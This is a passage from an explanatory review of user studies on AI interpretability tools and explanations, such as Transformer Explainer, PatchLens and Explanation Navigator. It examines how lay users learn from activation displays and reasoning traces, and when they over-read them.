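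People who used Transformer Explainer answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, so the differences would probably still be significant, but only narrowly.

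The questions covered how the model generates text, what attention does, and what temperature changes. Participants did not have to explain a particular output or predict how a new setting would affect a new prompt. They also took no test beforehand, so the result shows which group knew more afterwards but not how much anyone had learned.

The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but scored no better than people who had read the blog. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details in the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding, and that experimenting with the model helps people notice gaps in their knowledge.

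That explanation fits the pattern across topics. Transformer Explainer's advantages were clearest on the model's overall structure and on output probabilities, which users could explore directly. Scores were lower on the multilayer perceptron, a model component and the one topic without dedicated interactive elements. But that component may be harder to understand, so the pattern is only suggestive.

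### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

The main PatchLens experiment had 61 participants from the survey site Prolific. Lincroft and colleagues excluded anyone with a specialised degree in AI or experience of AI research, model development or university teaching. Fifty-two participants used generative AI at least several times a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a guided PatchLens tutorial or to Transformer Explainer, then gave everyone the same 13 multiple-choice questions.

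| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not establish that Transformer Explainer taught more. The tools can't be called equivalent either, because the interval also includes a PatchLens deficit of more than two questions. A PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question is unlikely. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions.

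The study had no pre-test, so the researchers could not measure what anyone had learned or adjust the scores for prior knowledge. Both groups did much better than the 3.25 correct answers that random guessing would average. But the study had no group without a tool, and frequent chatbot users might have known many of the answers already.

At the start, the Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI, while the PatchLens group had seen more about it in the media and used it somewhat more often. Adjusting for the two largest imbalances hardly changed the result (−1.28). The researchers had excluded four people from the PatchLens group and two from the other, mostly for repeatedly changing their answers to get past the screening. With all six included, the difference shrank to −0.54.

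The test's content is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to know what layer displays teach. To be fair to both tools, Lincroft and colleagues asked only about things people could learn from either one. For instance, participants had to say how a chatbot with a memory feature gets information from past conversations, and whether a model that writes "I am 99% sure" has calculated that probability. These questions test general knowledge of how language models work, which is closest to knowing the parts. None required people to read a grid, interpret a patch or predict an answer to a new prompt.

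The test was still not entirely neutral after this restriction, because all the answers to one question mentioned the model's "weights", a word that does not appear in the PatchLens tutorial. Removing that question reduced the difference to −0.91 out of 12.

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did but scored lower, although neither difference was statistically clear. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score better. The researchers also asked people, before and after, whether they could explain why a model gave one response instead of another. Agreement rose for more people in the PatchLens group, but the difference between the groups was again statistically unclear. This question was the only measure of whether people could explain a single output, and it relied on their own judgement.

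### Asking their own questions

The groups differed most clearly in the prompts they tried. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Nearly all the prompts that Transformer Explainer users ran just added words to the sentence already on the page, and nine of the 29 users ran no prompt. Part of this difference comes from the design, because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a working example.

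The tutorial strongly influenced what people asked. One unit uses a prompt about a favourite colour, supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. Participants adapted it to ask about a favourite pet and their mother's name. Another unit shows how a pattern of false sums affects the next answer. One participant adapted this to animals, stating that cats "are made up of small mice" and asking what small things dogs are made up of.

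Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool shows them what kinds of questions to ask. The prompts people write are useful for learning to predict a model, since they can guess the answer before running each one. But the researchers did not record such guesses, and they counted prompts rather than patches, so their figures do not show how often people tested a claim about the model's internals. One participant spent a long time on patching and still doubted that it had worked.

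PatchLens users found the session less mentally demanding (p = .009), and they complained more about operating the tool than about the subject. But 38% of them said the display was hard to understand, compared with 24% of the other group. Turning activations into words makes individual cells readable, but people still have to learn what the rows and columns mean.

The experiment does not directly test the intervention view, because the tools differ in much more than the ability to patch. They use different models and cover different material, and only one shows predictions layer by layer. A version of PatchLens with patching switched off would be a better comparison.

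### When everyone's scores fall

Interactivity alone does not guarantee learning, as an earlier experiment with 605 people shows. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) compared interactive web explainers with static PDF versions and with no tutorial. Each participant had one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity or the assumptions built into datasets. The evidence is indirect because the explainers did not show activations. They let people change inputs or settings and see the results. In the one on language models, for example, readers could hide a word in a sentence and see which words the model predicted in its place.

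Scores on language models fell in all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to understand because they are probabilistic, and that people may need more guidance. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may have been how the explainer represented the model.

A simpler explanation is that the second test was harder. The questions before the tutorial were about a model that summarised scientific papers, and the questions after it were about a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a legal brief. People who had no tutorial also did worse on the second set, which a poor tutorial cannot explain. So the result is weak evidence that language models are unusually hard to teach people about.

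A tutorial evidently made people feel more knowledgeable even when their scores did not improve. People who used the interactive explainer on language models raised their rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, and those who read the static version raised theirs by 0.15. The group without a tutorial showed no significant change.

Zhao and colleagues describe the interactive explainers as effective, mainly because scores rose on the other topics. On datasets, for example, correct answers rose from 53% to 67% in the group that used the interactive explainer, but they also rose from 46% to 58% in the group that had no tutorial. After adjusting for earlier scores, they found no significant difference between the interactive group and either of the other groups.

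The researchers also report that knowledge transferred to other topics, because people did about equally well on questions about their own topic and about topics they had not studied. But someone who had learned nothing could show the same pattern. The language-model group scored nearly the same on both kinds of question, even though its scores had fallen. The interactive group did better on unfamiliar topics than people without a tutorial (p = .001), which is stronger evidence of transfer, but it did not do significantly better than people who had read the PDF.

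To answer the questions, people had to identify likely problems with an AI system and choose remedies. This is closer to predicting behaviour than naming parts is, but it tests knowledge of broad risks, such as false legal citations, rather than how a particular model would respond to a given input.

### Watching a small network train

A display can show every unit and weight in a small network. *NeuroViz* (Rawassizadeh and Sharma, 2026) does this while the network trains. Green pulses show activations moving forwards, red pulses show the error moving back, and the weights change when the red pulses arrive. Users can also see the equation for each unit, so the tool shows how the network combines activations, which a display of activations alone does not.

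The researchers asked 31 graduate students to compare NeuroViz with six other tools, including TensorFlow Playground and Transformer Explainer. The students all studied computer science or data science and had already learned about neural networks, so they were not lay users. They spent five to seven minutes on each tool and then rated it.

NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 80.97 out of 100, but its lead over TensorFlow Playground (77.82) was not statistically significant. NeuroViz also had the highest average trust rating. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they thought neural networks were.

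These are opinions about the tools. Rawassizadeh and Sharma did not test whether the students knew the parts of a network or could explain or predict its output. One student remarked that a newcomer would not necessarily understand what was happening. A prediction test would be easy to add, since NeuroViz already lets users enter new values and press a button to see the network's answer. Users could write down a guess before pressing it.

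### Cables, shoes and a smartwatch

Some students have made such predictions without a formal test. In *Explainability via Interactivity?*, Wang and An (2021) gave a phone app to 30 design students with little or no machine learning experience. The students photographed objects around them, and an image classifier returned its three most likely labels. For each label, red squares marked the areas of the photo that contributed most to it.

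The squares came from a class activation map, a kind of saliency map that designers calculate from activations. For a given label, the value at position (x, y) is

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

where f₁ is the first unit's activation at that position and w₁ is its weight for the label. Suppose that two units have activations of 4 and 1 on a cable, and 1 and 3 on a hair clip beside it. If the weights for "snorkel" are 2 and 0.5, the cable scores 8.5 and the clip 3.5. If the weights for "hair slide" are 0 and 2, the cable scores 2 and the clip 6. The activations are the same in both cases, but the red squares would move from the cable to the clip.

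Wang and An interviewed three of the students, whom they call Jill, Ada and Sam. The classifier had labelled Jill's hair clip a snorkel when it lay next to some cables, and she reasoned that the cables looked like a snorkel's tube. It had given Ada's running shoe a 56.5% chance of being a sandal. She thought the colours made the shoe's upper and lower parts look like separate objects, and that poor lighting had contributed.

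Jill and Ada each gave a plausible explanation of a single output, but neither had tested it. Jill could have photographed the clip without the cables, and Ada could have moved the shoe into better light. Ada did photograph her suitcase from several angles, and the classifier recognised it from the front but labelled it a forklift from the side. From this one suitcase, she drew the broad conclusion that the classifier "doesn't seem to understand perspective".

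Sam was more systematic. He suspected that the classifier recognised his smartwatch partly by its lit screen, so he photographed it with the screen on and then dimmed. The classifier's confidence in "digital watch" fell from 82.3% to 29.1%. Next, he guessed that the arm mattered too. When he took the watch off, the classifier labelled it a remote control. He then predicted that any cylinder would work as well as an arm. He tested this by strapping the watch to a bottle, and the result supported his prediction.

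Sam formed a belief about the classifier, used it to predict how the classifier would respond to a new kind of photograph, and checked the answer. But this is one student's account of a few photographs, and Wang and An did not measure how often the students' predictions were right. Sam could also have run the same tests using only the labels and percentages. A second group using the same app without the red squares would have shown whether the maps helped.

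## Why people read too much into displays, and what helps

People can name a network's features confidently and still be wrong. One display of trait scores may have raised trust in a chatbot without improving the chatbot. Psychologists have studied this kind of overconfidence for decades, but most of their evidence comes from everyday devices or other kinds of AI explanation, so it applies only indirectly to activation displays.

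### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about how each one worked, and read an expert's account. Their ratings were lower after they wrote the explanations. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

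One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and probably wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. People who can name a system's main parts may also assume they understand how those parts work. A feature label could encourage the same mistake, because a viewer who reads "dog face" beside a unit may feel they know what the network does with that unit.

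In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI explanations produce this illusion. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Each cell gave a fact about the applicant, and its colour showed how far that fact had moved the estimate up or down from the average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's estimated risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load more applications and invent their own.

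Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online. Most people in each group said they had no practical knowledge of AI (73% and 64%), so both samples were mostly lay. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
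| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel they understood the model better, but after seeing their results they rated their understanding lower than they had before any explanation. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent longer on it (10.9 minutes compared with 6.7).

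The test was strict. Six of the questions asked people to place the model's estimate within a 20-point band, and a low score would make most people less confident. Every group had seen explanations before taking the test, so the study cannot show whether the explanations helped people predict. Someone can also give a lower rating without having found the particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, which suggests that part of the drop in ratings is a general loss of confidence.

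### From one prediction to the whole model

The loan table used Shapley values, which show how much each of the model's inputs contributed to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. They are local explanations, meaning that each set of values describes a single case. People can easily mistake them for rules about the whole model.

Suppose a model estimates a 60% risk for self-employed people in rural areas and 20% for everyone else, and that all four combinations of job type and area are equally common. The average estimate is 30%. For a self-employed rural applicant, self-employment and the rural area each have a Shapley value of 15 percentage points. For a self-employed applicant in a city, self-employment has a value of only 5 points, and changing the applicant's job type would not change the estimate at all. A viewer who sees only the rural applicant's values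 might wrongly conclude that self-employment always adds 15 points.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and Chromik and colleagues saw them make several mistakes. The participants remembered fragments, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, and missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that an effect would keep growing in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. All six realised that the inputs interacted, but often misjudged how much.

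Similarly, an activation display that shows a feature active on one input can lead people to form a belief about what the model does in general.

### From a highlighted region to a cause

Viewers may assume that a bright patch in a heatmap caused the model's answer. The heatmap for CLIP's "Despair" feature was brightest on bare floor, which shows that the brightest patch can fail to explain even why the feature itself activated.

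Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) add in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that people may confuse causes in the model with causes in the world. Why a system refused someone credit is a different question from why that person is not creditworthy, since a model can predict well from clues that don't cause the outcome. The network that judged a child's age from a hospital tag is an extreme case. A map that highlighted the tag would correctly explain the network's answer, but nobody could learn anything about puberty from it.

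Martens and colleagues make a general argument and do not measure how often lay users confuse the two. Jill, the student who thought some cables had made a classifier detect a snorkel, gave a causal explanation that nobody checked, but one interview cannot show how common such explanations are.

### Do pictures of the inside persuade?

Activation visualisations are similar to brain scans in that both show coloured activity inside a system that most viewers don't understand. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the scientific reasoning in short articles more highly when the articles included a brain image rather than a bar chart or no picture. The finding became a popular example of how scientific-looking pictures can persuade people.

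Later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image had little or no effect. The evidence is better for the 2008 finding by Deena Weisberg and colleagues that irrelevant text about the brain makes weak explanations more appealing.

The participants were judging written arguments, not predicting what a brain would do, so these results don't settle how people respond to activation displays. They do give a reason to doubt that every brightly coloured picture of a system's internals will persuade people. If the analogy holds, there may be more reason to be suspicious of a display's labels and captions than of its colours.

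### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People also over-read explanations when they want an answer that the explanation doesn't contain. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. A fictional applicant, Alex, had scored 31. Participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

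- Feature importance showed how much each of six facts about Alex had raised or lowered his score.
- A counterfactual showed the smallest set of changes that would give him a better score.
- Response curves showed how his score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

The interviewers asked which facts had mattered most, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions. People usually read the information they were shown correctly, but they rarely said that an answer was missing.

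All nine used the response curves to rank the facts by importance, often by choosing the steepest curve. But in a model that adds up its inputs, if Alex is average on a fact, that fact contributes nothing to his difference from the average, however steep its curve. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important. Four thought a negative contribution showed which way the fact should change. One of them reasoned that the values were too low and had to rise, but if having many loans had lowered Alex's score, taking out more could lower it further.

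Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", because people need to know details that an explanation leaves out to see its limits. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct the mistakes. One participant had ranked the facts from the curves, saw a similar ranking in the feature importance chart, and took the agreement as proof that the curves showed importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first reading.

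The researchers then built Explanation Navigator, a guide that tells users whether the explanation on screen can answer their question. It uses a language model to identify the user's question, then compares the question with a prepared description of the explanation, including its limits. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the guide tells the user why and shows one that can. For example, if someone looking at a response curve asks which fact matters most, the guide explains that the curve shows how the score changes as one fact varies, not how much that fact contributes to the current score. It then shows the feature importance chart.

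In an online experiment, 316 people each saw either feature importance or response curves. Of these people, 71% reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. One group had only a brief note on what the explanation showed. A second used a guide that stated the limits but offered no other explanation, and a third used the full guide. Both guide groups had to ask the guide at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without the guide, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people answered correctly.

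| Explanation | Brief note | Limits stated | Limits and another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All differences within each row were statistically significant. The full guide also raised accuracy on the four questions that the explanation could answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 percentage points for response curves. The improvement therefore did not come from people answering "cannot tell" to everything, which would have lowered their accuracy on those four questions.

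This is strong evidence that guidance can correct over-reading, at least in the short term. However, the test favoured the guide, because its descriptions listed misreadings from the interviews and the test asked about the same kinds. People with a guide also spent about six minutes longer on the study than those with the note, though extra time cannot explain the gap between the two guides, whose users took about equally long. The experiment did not include a guide that offered other explanations without stating limits, so the evidence against that approach comes only from the nine interviews. The experiment also tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they could predict the model's behaviour.

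### When a helpful explanation supports a wrong answer

People may also trust an explanation because it seems helpful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw the answers in a different format.

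| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| With the reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| With a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| With an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The result most relevant to displays is that people accepted more wrong answers when they said the reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published figures imply that they accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, but only about 22% when they didn't. When the explanation gave arguments for and against, the figures were about 45% and 50%, so finding it helpful was not linked to accepting more wrong answers.

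This link makes user ratings a poor way to choose between displays. It does not prove that perceived helpfulness caused the mistakes. Participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

The evidence that the two-sided format reduces mistakes is weaker. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the two-sided and answer-only groups differed by about seven judgements, and Palod and colleagues report no significance test for these figures. They describe the two-sided format as the only one that helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but people shown the summaries also did slightly better on both counts than people shown only the answers.

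### Stating the limits

The best-tested remedy is to state an explanation's scope, but it has been tested only with explanations other than activation visualisations. The results of Xuan and colleagues suggest that the form of the statement matters. Even the group with the lowest scores had a note on what the explanation showed. Groups whose guide addressed a particular question scored higher, and the group whose full guide also showed where to find the answer scored highest. Stating limits without offering an alternative also had a drawback, since people with that guide rated the feature importance chart as less detailed than people with the note did.

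Explanations of an activation display's limits would be easy to prepare in advance. If someone looking at a feature's strongest examples asked whether the model would use that feature on a new photograph, a guide could explain that the examples don't show this and offer the result of an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues recommend explaining limits beside a patching result, but they did not test the effect of such explanations separately.

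### Counterexamples and weaker responses

Showing moderate activations would address the problem with top-activating examples. In the invented example of the dog-face unit, 900 of the 1,000 photographs with moderate activations showed cars. If a display added three random photographs from that middle range, the chance that none showed a car would be about one in 1,000. Adding lookalikes that leave the unit inactive would show which plausible descriptions are too broad.

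None of the experiments described here tested either addition as a remedy. Zimmermann and colleagues used moderately activating photographs as test questions, not as examples to learn from. In the 2020 experiments, full panels worked better than single images, but the panels also contained more images, so this result does not isolate the effect of weak examples.

Comments from people who thought aloud over the loan table hint that counterexamples could help. One person noticed a case that contradicted his rule about credit history, and another found an unusually strong effect and realised that the inputs interacted. Such surprises often led people to look more closely. But some found it hard to decide whether an outlier called for a new rule, so a display would probably need to show how common each kind of example is.

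### Predicting before the reveal

Asking people to commit to a prediction makes their beliefs testable, but the feedback seems to matter more than the prediction. In the loan study, people's ratings of their own understanding fell after they saw the results, but not after they answered the prediction questions. The participants were mostly lay users of another kind of explanation, and the finding concerns their confidence, not their accuracy.

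All participants in the 2020 experiments on single units and in the baseball experiment received feedback, so the results cannot show what feedback added. Researchers could test the remedy on an activation display by asking one group to predict each output before seeing it and showing another group the same outputs without asking for predictions. They would then test both groups on new inputs without feedback.

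### Letting people intervene

In studies, people have changed activations using a chatbot dashboard, sliders or PatchLens's guided activities, but none of these studies isolated how changing activations affects whether people read too much into displays.

The loan study suggests that letting people experiment is not enough to stop them overestimating their understanding. Its participants could change an applicant's details and see how the estimate changed, yet most rated their understanding higher after exploring than after seeing their test results. The online group explored for an average of only 3.8 minutes, and nobody asked them to test a particular belief. Sam, the student with the smartwatch, learned more from his experiments because he first said what he expected and then chose a photograph that could prove him wrong.
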